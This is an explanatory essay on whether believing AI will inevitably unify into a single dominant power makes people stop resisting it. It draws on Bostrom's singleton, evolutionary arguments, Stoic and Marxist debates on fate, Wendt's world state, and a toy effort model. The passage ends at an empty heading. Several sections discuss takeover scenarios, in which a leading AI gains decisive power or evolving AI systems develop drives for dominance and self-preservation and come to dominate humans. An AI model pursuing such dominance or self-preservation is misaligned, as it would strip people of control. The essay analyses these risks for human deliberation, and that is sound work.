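# Does believing that AI will inevitably unify make people stop resisting it?

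## The forecast that AI will unify, and three ways people may respond

AI unification is the merging or elimination of AI systems, or of the firms and states that control them, until one holds decisive power. Rival companies and governments currently build many AI systems, and none dominates the rest. Some writers on AI forecast that this rivalry will end with a single winner, and some of them call that outcome inevitable.

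Believing that AI will inevitably unify may change how people act, whether or not the forecast comes true. Someone who thinks the outcome is certain might drop out of campaigns for AI regulation, campaign harder while there is still time, or stop trying to prevent unification and instead try to make sure that the right side wins. No published study appears to measure which of these happens. The evidence therefore has to come from logic, models and research on similar beliefs, chiefly about climate change and nuclear war, and it applies only partly to AI.

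### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the single-winner outcome its usual name, a "singleton", meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

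Under this definition, a singleton could be a superintelligent computer that no rival could threaten, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton without a government, in which everyone adopts and enforces the same moral code and so acts as one. A singleton could contain a great variety of people and organisations with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

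Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Any of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that may have no solution in a world of independent powers. But a bad singleton could ruin the whole civilisation because, unlike a badly run state, it would have no neighbours that could take in its people or gain ground on it. Someone who expects a good singleton may not want to resist it, and it would be a mistake to read their inaction as despair.

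The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers or AI systems persist and none dominates. It could have three or four powerful AI systems in a standoff, or millions of them in a market.

### The argument from evolution

A singleton could form if somebody got a large technological lead and used it to stop everyone else from catching up. A different argument, based on biology, makes unification look more like a law of nature.

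In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life had grown more complex through a small number of major evolutionary transitions. In each transition, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes. Two kinds of simple single-celled organism formed the type of complex cell found in plants and animals, and cells later formed bodies. The case for AI unification uses three parts of this theory and adds a step.

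First, cooperation has to be beneficial. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, emphasises synergy, meaning that units acting together achieve something that the same number of isolated units cannot. Much of the benefit comes from division of labour. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give the example of certain bacteria in which some cells photosynthesise and others turn nitrogen into ammonia. One cell cannot easily do both, because oxygen from photosynthesis rapidly destroys the enzyme that processes the nitrogen.

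The group then has to keep conflict among its members down, since any cooperative group attracts cheats, which take the benefits and skip the cost. West and colleagues work out when the conflict disappears. Suppose an animal can either help another to produce *B* offspring, to which the helper has relatedness *r*ₕ, or produce *C* offspring of its own, to which it has relatedness *r*ₒ. Natural selection favours helping when

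*r*ₕ*B* − *r*ₒ*C* > 0.

When the two values of *r* are equal, they cancel, and the condition becomes *B* > *C*. The helper then does whatever yields the most offspring in total, so its interest coincides with the group's. This happens among genetically identical cells, where both values are 1, and in families whose parents mate for life, where a full sibling is as close a relative as a child and both values are ½. Policing can also partly align these interests, as when honeybee workers destroy the eggs that other workers lay.

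The remaining part is competition between groups. Szathmáry describes a model of very early life in which small compartments each hold a few kinds of gene. Inside a compartment, a gene that copies itself quickly can crowd out the others. But when compartments divide, chance gives their offspring different mixtures, and those with a balanced mixture do better. Selection among compartments can therefore limit the spread of selfish genes.

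The forecast extends this reasoning from genes and cells to AI agents. Agents that specialise and share information outperform agents that work alone. Groups that suppress internal conflict outperform groups that do not, and the stronger groups absorb or eliminate the weaker until, the argument goes, only one is left. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made an early version of the case for software copies of human brains, which would be easy to duplicate. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* treats his paper as additional support for the forecast that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper, adds that intelligent members are more useful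 to a group but simple ones are easier to control, and that in past transitions the members repeatedly became simpler.

Biology has no example of the last step, in which everything joins into one individual. Evolutionary transitions usually produce many larger individuals, as when cells joined to form countless separate animals. Competition between groups also restrains their members, and that pressure weakens as rival groups disappear and ends when only one is left. Bostrom bases his case for a single winner on human history instead. He sees a trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's international organisations, and he extrapolates it to one agency at the top.

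The biological pattern is also less regular than the extrapolation requires. Szathmáry limits the rise in complexity to certain lineages and grants that bacteria and similar organisms still dominate the planet. He offers, as a starting hypothesis, that chance could explain the rise. Because living things cannot fall below some minimum complexity, random change in either direction would raise the average over time. West and colleagues find that transitions need extreme conditions and that many cooperative groups are not moving towards one. Slime mould cells gather into a single body in harsh times but keep the ability to live alone. In the species that West and colleagues survey, bodies that cannot return to single-celled life evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after division, so that the group was a clone. They add that greater benefits from cooperation cannot make up for lower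 relatedness.

Researchers disagree about whether human society has made a transition. West and colleagues list it among the groups that have not, while Szathmáry includes societies with language in his list of transitions. The comparison suggests that for AI, it matters which systems are merging. Thousands of copies of one company's model are somewhat like a clone, while the rival systems of different companies are more like the slime mould. The likeness is loose, since identical software does not guarantee identical interests, but it supports unity among one developer's systems more than unity among all developers' systems.

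Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether AI development is Darwinian enough for any of this to apply. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object to the claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels are more worried. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release on their April 2026 paper, describes systems that copy themselves, vary and compete for resources that humans need. Boudry answered that they had overstated how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious harm. They fear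 many evolving AIs dominating humans, which could happen without the AIs unifying.

### A forecast in dispute

Bostrom judged it only "more likely true than not" that a singleton will eventually form. The blog essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues for the multipolar outcome, largely because of timing. To win outright, the leading AI would have to improve itself through many rounds before its rivals caught up. If training each successor takes three to six months, a developer with a six-month lead gets through only one or two rounds. The essay also suggests that returns on self-improvement probably diminish, and predicts that weaker AIs will combine against a leader that could beat any one of them alone, as players do in strategy games.

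The same essay also gives the opposing argument, that small leads can compound and that AIs may escape the internal friction that stops human organisations from growing without limit. Its writer leans only weakly towards a multipolar future and calls confident prediction here foolhardy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how human-level AI might lead to superintelligence, describes a third possibility that blurs the line between a unified and a multipolar future. Many agents form a powerful collective, either under central direction or through something like a market. In the market version, the agents could coordinate a great deal with no one in charge.

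### Four claims under one word

People who call unification inevitable may mean any of four things, and the differences bear directly on what a listener should do.

People who say AI will inevitably unify may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. On this unconditional claim, the probability of unification is close to 1 under every policy people could adopt.

People who call an outcome inevitable may mean that it will happen unless people act. That conditional claim puts the probability close to 1 on the present course and lower on some other course that is still open. The HUN-REN release mixes unconditional and conditional claims. Steels finds it "inevitable" that AI development will tap into the power of evolution, but Szathmáry begins his warning that AI could replace or dominate humans with "If we fail to act". A reader who remembers only Steels's remark could come away with the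 wrong forecast.

People who forecast that AI will unify may mean that unification is the usual tendency, and tendencies have exceptions. Bostrom's claim that there is a trend towards larger political units is of this kind. He allowed that "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely if the singleton's costs and risks outweighed its benefits.

Some people who say that AI will unify may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does, but that people can still affect when it happens, who controls the result and what protections everyone else keeps.

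This last view shows how an inevitability belief differs from fatalism. An inevitability belief is the belief that an outcome will certainly or almost certainly occur. Fatalism adds that nothing one does affects whether or how it occurs. Car owners know their cars will eventually break down for good, but most still change the oil because maintenance affects how long the car lasts and whether it breaks down in the driveway or on the motorway. An owner who stops changing the oil because the car "will break down anyway" has become a fatalist about it. Whether believing an outcome is inevitable gives anyone a good reason to become a fatalist is a question for philosophy, while whether people do become fatalists is a question for psychology and history.

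### Three predictions

Effort here means actions that require some personal sacrifice. It includes governance work, such as drafting laws, negotiating treaties, inspecting AI developers and voting on the issue. It also includes building coalitions of states, firms, unions or campaign groups that could check a leading power together, and resisting concentrated power, for example by blocking mergers, refusing to build certain systems, exposing abuses or protesting. Worry and agreement with a survey statement do not count, although both may help to predict effort.

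The most pessimistic prediction is demobilization, in which people put less effort into resisting because they conclude that their contribution is wasted, and spend their time and money on something else. A second prediction is urgency, in which the forecast alarms people into doing more, and sooner. Szathmáry and his co-authors plainly hope for this, since they paired their warning with a call for central human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

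The third prediction, redirection, is that people will stop trying to prevent unification and instead try to achieve it themselves or shape its terms. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* lays out the reasoning. If one AI will take everything, the most important thing is for people who know how to make it safe to build it first, so they race and give up as much safety as the race requires. A person who reasons this way may work extremely hard, and some current leaders of AI companies have talked in similar terms. But the essay also points out that someone who fears a singleton could race just to keep the leader's margin small, and that person is still trying to prevent unification.

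Two quantities, measured separately, would tell the predictions apart:

| Prediction | Effort to prevent unification | Effort to win it or shape its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Demobilization | Falls | Falls or stays flat |
| Urgency | Rises, and comes sooner | May go either way |
| Redirection | Falls | Rises |

Researchers who measure only total activity can miss people redirecting their effort. Suppose a campaigner leaves a treaty organisation for a job at the leading AI company, hoping to steer it from inside. Total effort stays about the same, but preventive effort drops. Researchers who measure only preventive effort would wrongly count the campaigner as having given up.

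It is also hard to separate cause and effect. People who are already exhausted by politics may adopt the belief because it excuses them from further work, and a company that expects to win has a motive to tell everyone else that resistance is useless. A correlation between belief and inactivity would therefore not show that the belief caused the inactivity. The best evidence would come from an experiment that changed the belief in some people but not others, then recorded what both groups did over the following months. The experiment would also need to control which of the four claims participants heard. "It will happen unless people act" invites urgency, while "only the terms are open" invites redirection, so a result for one claim may not hold for the others.

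## Whether inevitability would make effort pointless

Even if AI systems will unify, campaigning against unification is not necessarily a waste of time. Ancient Greek philosophers debated whether people should do nothing about an event if it is going to happen anyway, and their arguments against doing nothing still work for some kinds of inevitability.

### The Idle Argument

In *De Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero describes what the Greeks called the *argos logos*, or idle argument. A sick person is deciding whether to call a doctor, and someone reasons as follows:

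1. Either it is your fate to recover from this illness, or it is your fate not to recover.
2. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing at all in life. That is a good reason to suspect a mistake, though it does not show where the mistake is. He also points out that the argument does not depend on fate. It works just as well if "it is your fate to recover" is replaced with "it has always been true that you will recover", so someone who has never believed in fate can still fall for it.

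The mistake is in the phrase "whether or not you call a doctor", which has two meanings. It can mean that you will recover and will either call a doctor or not, or that you would recover even if you didn't call one. Calling a doctor is pointless only if the second is true, but a true prediction that you will recover supports only the first. Similarly, a student who will pass an exam on Monday may pass because she will study on Sunday.

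### Chrysippus's reply

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the argument that this makes effort pointless. He said that some outcomes are fated on their own and others only together with the acts that produce them.

Chrysippus's example of an outcome fated on its own is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. Other fated outcomes depend on other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that can't happen whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. Likewise, Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus's word for such linked events is usually translated "confatal". If a patient is going to recover because a doctor treats her, then calling the doctor is as much a part of her fate as getting well.

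Knowing that something will happen therefore does not tell you whether your actions help to cause it. That depends on how it comes about. AI unification would result from things people do, such as funding data centres, approving mergers and walking out of treaty talks, so it is more like the birth of Oedipus than the day of Socrates' death.

The reply is more encouraging for the patient than for an opponent of unification, however. The patient wants the predicted outcome and has learned that her efforts may help cause it. For the opponent, a true prediction means that resistance will fail or that too few people will attempt it. Chrysippus gives the opponent a reason to think that surrender could help cause unification, but no reason to think that resistance would succeed.

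Someone who is still deciding what to do faces a further difficulty. Suppose the patient is certain she will recover but thinks she might or might not call the doctor. To be consistent, she has to believe she will recover either way, because if she saw any chance of staying at home and dying, she would not be certain of recovery. So she can be certain and still have an open choice only if calling the doctor makes no difference to her recovery, which is what the Idle Argument was trying to prove.

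She can escape this reasoning by asking what the prediction assumed. If it assumed that she would see a doctor, then once she seriously considers staying at home, she should doubt the prediction too. Forecasts about AI need the same check. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of unification because they expect weak regulation has not said what would happen under strong regulation, which a legislator needs to know when deciding how to vote.

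Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, thought that Chrysippus had argued carelessly. Carneades argued that if a connected web of prior causes produces everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had tried to reconcile fate with choice by comparing the mind to a roller. Someone has to push a roller to start it, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, an impression from outside prompts a person's decision without making it for them. Cicero thought that Chrysippus had ended up supporting necessity against his will.

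The Idle Argument fails whichever side is right about free will, because choices have effects even if every choice has causes. A thermostat has no free will, but it still affects the temperature of the house.

### Where the argument still holds

People may mean four things when they call unification inevitable, and three of them leave some effort worthwhile. If they mean that unification is certain only if nobody acts, action could stop it. If they mean that there is a tendency toward unification, people can try to produce an exception. If they mean that unification is certain but its terms are open, trying to prevent it is pointless, but people can still try to improve the terms.

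The Idle Argument works only if unification will happen whatever anyone does. But that premise already assumes the argument's conclusion, that effort makes no difference. Anyone who asserts the premise needs separate evidence that every available policy leads to unification. The argument from evolution does not provide it, since biologists find that groups merge into larger individuals only under unusual conditions.

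Socrates could not change the day of his death, but he could choose how to spend it. Similarly, even if AI will unify whatever people do, they may still be able to influence how it happens.

### Why work for what must come?

Marxists faced this problem in practice. The *Communist Manifesto* calls the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable" (quoted in Socialist Studies, *Historical Inevitability*, 2024). The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler thought it was contradictory to organize for an inevitable outcome, because nobody forms a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

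The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), replied that comparing a revolution to an eclipse was absurd, because human action helps bring about a revolution but not an eclipse. He let *S* be the sum of the circumstances needed to produce an event by a certain date, and *a* be one supporter's contribution. If the supporter hears that the event is certain and stops working, the sum falls to *S* − *a*. Unless somebody else makes up the difference, the event will come late, incompletely, or not at all. A careful forecaster would have to allow for the people who stop working and also for those whom the forecast inspires to work harder.

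This shows that supporters cannot all stop working, but not that any particular supporter must continue. A movement may have more support than it needs, or somebody else may step in, as Plekhanov allowed. He also limited the argument to people whose contribution is not zero. In a movement of a million, one member's contribution may be so close to zero that the argument gives them little reason to act.

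Plekhanov's second argument was psychological. He thought that people waver less when they see their own actions as a necessary part of a necessary process, and he quoted Luther's "Here I stand, I can do no other". As evidence, he cited the energy of the Puritans in seventeenth-century England and of the early Muslims. He also repeated the scientist Joseph Priestley's boast that nobody was more vigorous than his own sect, the believers in necessity. Plekhanov admitted that he did not know how active the sect had really been.

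These examples are weak evidence about cause and effect. Plekhanov chose movements that had succeeded, and energetic movements may adopt doctrines of destiny because they are already winning. His treatment of idle believers is also one-sided. He blamed their upbringing and said that hearing about inevitability was only the last drop in a nearly full cup. But on that account, hearing about it still triggered their idleness. If the belief can strengthen resolute people, it can presumably also give half-hearted people an excuse to do nothing. William Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, also found Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory, though he thought Marxism could do without settling that issue.

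Plekhanov thought it "very possible" that a strong person who opposed an event would resist less vigorously after concluding that it was inevitable. He added that people usually reach that conclusion when the forces favouring the event are already strong, and that opponents' loss of energy then makes the event more likely. In other opponents, he thought, the same belief would produce "the vigour of despair". He did not estimate how many would react each way.

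The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen, who took up Stammler's question in his essay *Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism*, gave a more precise answer to it. In a footnote in his earlier book on Marx's theory of history, discussed in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), he held that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is because of what rational people will predictably do, not despite it. On this view, the revolution will happen because workers will have good reasons to revolt and enough of them will act on those reasons, so it can be inevitable and still depend on what people do.

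If enough others are bound to revolt, any one worker could still stay at home and enjoy the results. Each worker needs some further reason to join, such as fairness to the others, a wish to make the revolution come sooner, or uncertainty about whether enough others will revolt.

Many forecasts of AI unification have the structure that Cohen described. In them, developers race because they fear losing, investors back the leader, and weaker firms sell themselves while they still have something to sell. These forecasts depend on people's reasons, so if a treaty or a competition law made merging more costly, those reasons would change and forecasters would have to start again. Calling unification inevitable therefore assumes that nobody will change the incentives in time.

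### Wendt's world state

The closest academic dispute is about the unification of states. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argued that a single body will eventually hold a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years, but his argument did not depend on the guess.

Two forces drive the process in Wendt's theory. People and groups struggle for others to recognise them as equals, and rivalry between states makes weapons steadily more destructive, which makes it more dangerous to refuse that recognition. States respond to each crisis by binding themselves more closely, until they form a world state and the process stabilises. As evidence of a trend, he cited an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. He also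 borrowed a term from the biologist Leo Buss and wrote that the whole system would become an "individual", which is very close to the biological argument for AI unification.

Wendt insisted that he was not a fatalist. He thought the end was fixed but the speed and the route were not, and that progress could stall for long periods. He claimed that a world state would emerge "whether or not anyone intends to bring it about", which is weaker than claiming that it will emerge whatever people do. One of his illustrations is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Almost no white family in the model objects to a mixed neighbourhood, but a few leave when the first black family moves in, and more leave after the second. Eventually the families' own decisions leave the neighbourhood with no white families, though nobody intended that result.

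Wendt's theory led him to advise states to join international institutions early and get the best terms they can in the emerging global constitution, instead of going down with "the ship of national sovereignty". This redirects effort from keeping sovereignty to bargaining over what replaces it. People who believe a world state is inevitable might help it along peacefully, but Wendt warned that they might also use the belief to justify forcing history forward, even by war. He gave Nazism and Bolshevism as examples of where that sort of faith has led.

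Vaughn Shannon's *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) criticizes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt was a founder of constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that states and their interests are partly products of shared ideas and so are open to change. Shannon thought Wendt had abandoned the school's central insight that nothing in human history is inevitable. According to the paper's abstract, belief in a fixed end brings a "withering of agency" and draws attention away from the conditions that could make a world state possible. Marxists had faced a similar charge. In *Rationality and Class Struggle*, Levine and Wright complain that critics automatically accuse theories like Cohen's of a "mechanistic" politics that leaves no real role for people or classes.

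In a critique printed with Wendt's reply (Shannon and Wendt 2005), Shannon argued that explaining events by the outcome they lead to "conceptually denies" agency and also undermines it in practice. Wendt replied that this way of thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions contribute, or fail to contribute, to the final result. He said it also gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

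Wendt has the stronger logical argument because, as Chrysippus argued, an end can be certain and still depend on what people do. The practical dispute is harder to judge because both sides made claims about how a belief changes behaviour, which can't be settled by analysing concepts. Wendt's appeal to hope also works only for people who, like him, want a world state.

Ten years later he changed his account in a way that helps the opponents. In his talk *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) still called a world state inevitable, but now considered the moral case for it essential to explaining why it would happen. He conceded that nobody could force the United States to join. Americans would choose between their national and liberal democratic identities, and he expected them eventually to choose the liberal democratic one. This is Cohen's kind of inevitability, in which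 the outcome is certain because the forecaster is confident about how people will choose. But if good arguments help to bring about a world state, opponents could help to stop it by arguing well against it.

The dispute applies only partly to AI. Wendt is "somewhat of an outlier" even among scholars of world government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. He also expected a slow and largely voluntary process, and argued that a despotic world state would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. An AI developer with a sudden technological lead would not need anyone's consent and might be able to suppress such a struggle, so advice to bargain for good terms would be much less useful.

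### Treating a disaster as certain in order to prevent it

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy wanted to use the belief that a catastrophe is inevitable to make people resist it. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people often know a disaster is coming but do not act because they do not really believe it. As long as it is one possibility among many, they can hope for one of the others. Dupuy's remedy, which he called enlightened doomsaying, is to think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and work back from there to what must be done today.

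If a warning that catastrophe is inevitable leads people to prevent it, the warning was false. Anyone who foresees this can stop believing the warning and relax. Dupuy discussed the biblical prophet Jonah, who was sent to announce the destruction of Nineveh. The people repented, God spared the city, and Jonah was angry that his prophecy had not come true.

Dupuy answered with a different picture of time, which he called "projected time". We normally think of the future as a tree of branching possibilities. In projected time, people treat the future as a single fixed point and react to it, and the future they expect has to be one that their reactions would bring about. A company's production plan works like this when everybody believes in it and makes it come true by acting on it.

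A catastrophe that people prevent cannot be such a fixed point, because believing in it leads them to prevent it. So Dupuy added a small amount of uncertainty. People expect to avoid the catastrophe, but they know an accident could still bring it about. That chance, however small, keeps the threat credible. His model was nuclear deterrence, in which near-accidents remind both sides that the war they are avoiding could still happen.

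This answer avoids the contradiction by giving up the certainty. A catastrophe that will happen unless people keep preventing it, and that might happen by accident even then, is not unconditionally inevitable. The remaining claim is that people will work harder to prevent a disaster if they picture it as their destination than if they picture it as a risk. That may be true of some people, but it needs to be tested in experiments. The comparison with deterrence is also doubtful for AI, since deterrence has lasted long enough to produce many near-accidents, while a developer might take decisive power without any previous near miss.

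### When stopping makes sense

None of these replies shows that people should always keep going. Plekhanov agreed that even someone who longed to see an eclipse would not join a party to bring it about if it was certain to happen without help. He called this abstention from useless action rather than real passivity. If AI unification were like an eclipse, people would be sensible to stop trying to prevent it, and it would be unfair to call them defeatist.

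False hope can also do harm. A patient with an incurable illness who spends her last year travelling between clinics loses time she could have spent otherwise, and she may refuse care that would have made the year bearable. Campaigners who spent a decade trying to stop an unstoppable merger of AI developers would likewise lose time they could have given to other causes, and they might be too late to influence the merger's terms. If a group of governments were certain to create a single AI authority, a country that boycotted the negotiations on principle would leave others to write the rules on appeals and sharing benefits.

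Some people would resist anyway, because they do not want to take part in something they consider wrong. An engineer can refuse to work on a system that others will certainly build, because she objects to building it herself, whether or not her refusal changes the result.

But the case for giving up resistance depends on good evidence that the outcome cannot be changed. We have that evidence for an eclipse, which astronomers can calculate without knowing anything about what people want. The evidence for AI unification is much weaker, because any forecast has to assume what governments, companies and voters will do, at least while people still control the systems.

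The two cases can still look alike to one person. A nurse in Lisbon has no vote in the United States or China and knows nobody at an AI company. Even if a merger of American developers depends entirely on human decisions, she may have almost as little influence over it as over the moon. She may reasonably conclude that her time is better used elsewhere. But her reason is that her influence is small, and that reason would be just as good if the merger were only fifty per cent likely.

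## How a forecast changes the value of effort: a worked model

The nurse in Lisbon has almost no influence over whether AI unifies, however likely that is. For someone with more influence, such as a legislator or an engineer at an AI company, the probability affects how much an hour's work achieves. A small model shows how, though its numbers are only illustrative and nobody has estimated the real ones.

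### What one more unit of effort achieves

Let *P* be the chance that AI will unify, and let *E* be the total effort that people put into preventing it. Effort lowers the odds of unification, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose each unit of effort cuts the odds by about 1 per cent. Then *P* falls along an S-shaped logistic curve,

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *bE*,

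where *b* = 0.01 and *a* sets how likely unification is if nobody makes any effort. One more unit lowers *P* by about *bP*(1 − *P*).

At *P* = 0.5 the odds are 1 to 1, and cutting them by 1 per cent lowers the chance of unification from 50 per cent to 49.75 per cent. At *P* = 0.99 the odds are 99 to 1, and the same cut lowers the chance from 99 per cent to 98.99 per cent. Political parties send canvassers to close constituencies rather than safe ones for much the same reason.

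Suppose that somebody values preventing unification at 100, in the same units as the cost of their effort. One more unit of effort is then worth 100 × 0.01 × *P*(1 − *P*), or *P*(1 − *P*). If their estimate of *P*, the probability of unification, rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the value of one more unit of effort falls by a factor of about 25, from 0.25 to 0.0099.

The formula is symmetrical, so effort is also worth 0.0099 at *P* = 0.01. Someone who is sure that rival AI companies will always keep one another in check has as little reason to act as someone who is sure that one company will win. The effect of an alarming forecast therefore depends on what the listener believed before. Raising their estimate from 1 to 50 per cent makes their effort 25 times as valuable, and raising it from 50 to 99 per cent returns the value to where it started.

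In this model, believing that unification is inevitable means having a *P* close to 1, and fatalism about prevention means having a *b* of zero. Someone with *P* = 0.99 who is not a fatalist thinks effort achieves a little, which may be enough if the stakes are high. If preventing unification is worth 1,000 instead of 100, a unit of effort at *P* = 0.99 is worth 0.099. People who expect a singleton to ruin civilisation may therefore keep resisting at odds that would make others give up.

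### Working on the terms instead

People can also work on the terms of unification, but this work pays off only if unification happens. If a unit of it is worth 0.06 in that case, it is worth 0.06*P* in advance. It overtakes prevention at *P* = 0.94, where both are worth 0.0564. The best choice also depends on what a unit of effort costs:

| *P* | Value of prevention | Value of work on terms | Best choice if a unit costs 0.05 | Best choice if a unit costs 0.08 |
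|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0006 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | Prevention | Prevention |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.054 | Prevention | Prevention |
| 0.94 | 0.0564 | 0.0564 | Either | Do nothing |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0594 | Terms | Do nothing |

At *P* = 0.99, someone whose effort costs 0.05 a unit redirects it to the terms of unification, and someone whose effort costs 0.08 stops. An engineer at a leading AI company might have the lower cost because she can do this work as part of her job, while a teacher would have to give up evenings and weekends. The same forecast, believed equally firmly, could therefore lead the engineer to redirect her effort and the teacher to stop.

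Near-certainty does not make people do more to prevent unification anywhere in the table. A forecast can make prevention urgent if it is conditional and comes with a deadline. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of unification is 99 per cent if nobody acts but 50 per cent if the present campaigns continue. A listener who expects the campaigns to continue should use *P* = 0.5, so a unit of effort is worth 0.25. Without a deadline, though, that effort may be worth just as much next year, in which case the listener has no reason to start now.

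Suppose the forecaster adds that after this year one company will be too far ahead for anyone to stop, so *b* will fall to zero. A unit of effort is still worth 0.25 this year but will be worth nothing afterwards, so the listener should hurry. The deadline would not be a reason to hurry if *P* were 0.99 regardless of the campaigns, because a unit of effort this year would then be worth only 0.0099, too little to justify the effort.

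### When effort depends on other people's effort

A group that judges each unit of effort separately can wrongly reject a campaign that is worthwhile as a whole. If *P* starts at 0.99, lowering the chance of unification to 50 per cent takes about 460 units of effort. At 0.05 each, these units cost 23 in total, and the reduction is worth 49. Yet each of the first 170 or so units is worth less than it costs.

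Suppose 460 people can each contribute one unit at a cost of 0.05, and each values prevention at 100. If they all expect nobody else to contribute, a contribution is worth 0.0099 to each of them, so nobody contributes and the chance of unification is 99 per cent, as they expected. If they all expect everyone else to contribute, a contribution is worth about 0.25 to each of them, so everyone contributes and the chance is about 50 per cent, again as they expected. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only person to act differently.

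A public forecast can determine which equilibrium the group reaches. When a respected forecaster announces that unification is 99 per cent certain, each of the 460 people hears it and knows that the others have heard it. Someone who privately doubts the forecast may still expect the others to give up, which makes giving up sensible. The forecast then comes true, but a forecast of 50 per cent would also have come true.

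Unlike real people, the 460 people in this model are all alike. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies groups whose members have different thresholds, where a person's threshold is the number or proportion of the group that must join before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

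Then he replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. He suggested that the model also fits strikes, where being one of only a few is dangerous, and voting, where people do not want to waste their vote.

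Suppose each of 100 engineers will refuse to work on a merger of AI developers once a certain number of the others have refused, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. A forecast that the merger is inevitable could raise one engineer's threshold from 1 to 2 and have no effect on the other 99. Only the engineer with a threshold of 0 would then refuse, instead of all 100. A researcher who measured the forecast's average effect on the engineers' attitudes would find almost nothing.

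The collapse depends partly on how rigidly people follow their thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives each person a small chance of acting too early or failing to act when their threshold is reached. This made the group's behaviour more predictable, because someone acting out of turn could fill a gap in the thresholds. Even groups without an instigator sometimes got started by accident, and these effects grew with the size of the group. A large movement could therefore survive losing one early joiner, but a forecast that made thousands of members more hesitant would still seriously threaten it.

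### Forecasts that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his fictional example, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until depositors hear a rumour that it can't pay them. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton thought the same thing could happen with war. Two nations that believe war is "inevitable" treat each other's moves as threats and build up arms, and their preparations help cause the war.

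He also recognised the opposite case, a forecast that defeats itself as Jonah's warning to Nineveh did, and called it a "suicidal prophecy".

Merton doubted that correcting false beliefs is enough to break the circle, and thought institutions had to change. Around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. The economic recovery presumably helped too, but insured depositors no longer had to guess whether others would withdraw their money. Opponents of AI unification could copy this with a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. None of the 460 people would then risk contributing to a campaign that nobody else joined.

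It is hard to show that a particular forecast fulfilled itself. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) proposed asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. A bank can fail because depositors expected it to or because it was insolvent, and the two kinds of failure can look the same from the outside. If AI unifies after many people have predicted it, their predictions may have caused it or may only have been correct.

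Biggs also questioned Merton's main example, in which white Americans believed Black Americans were less intelligent, gave them worse schools, and then cited the results as proof. He suspected the belief was more of a rationalization for hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief alone would not have improved the schools. Similarly, a company that calls a merger inevitable may just want it, and might pursue it as hard without believing the forecast.

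### Why a single prize speeds up the race

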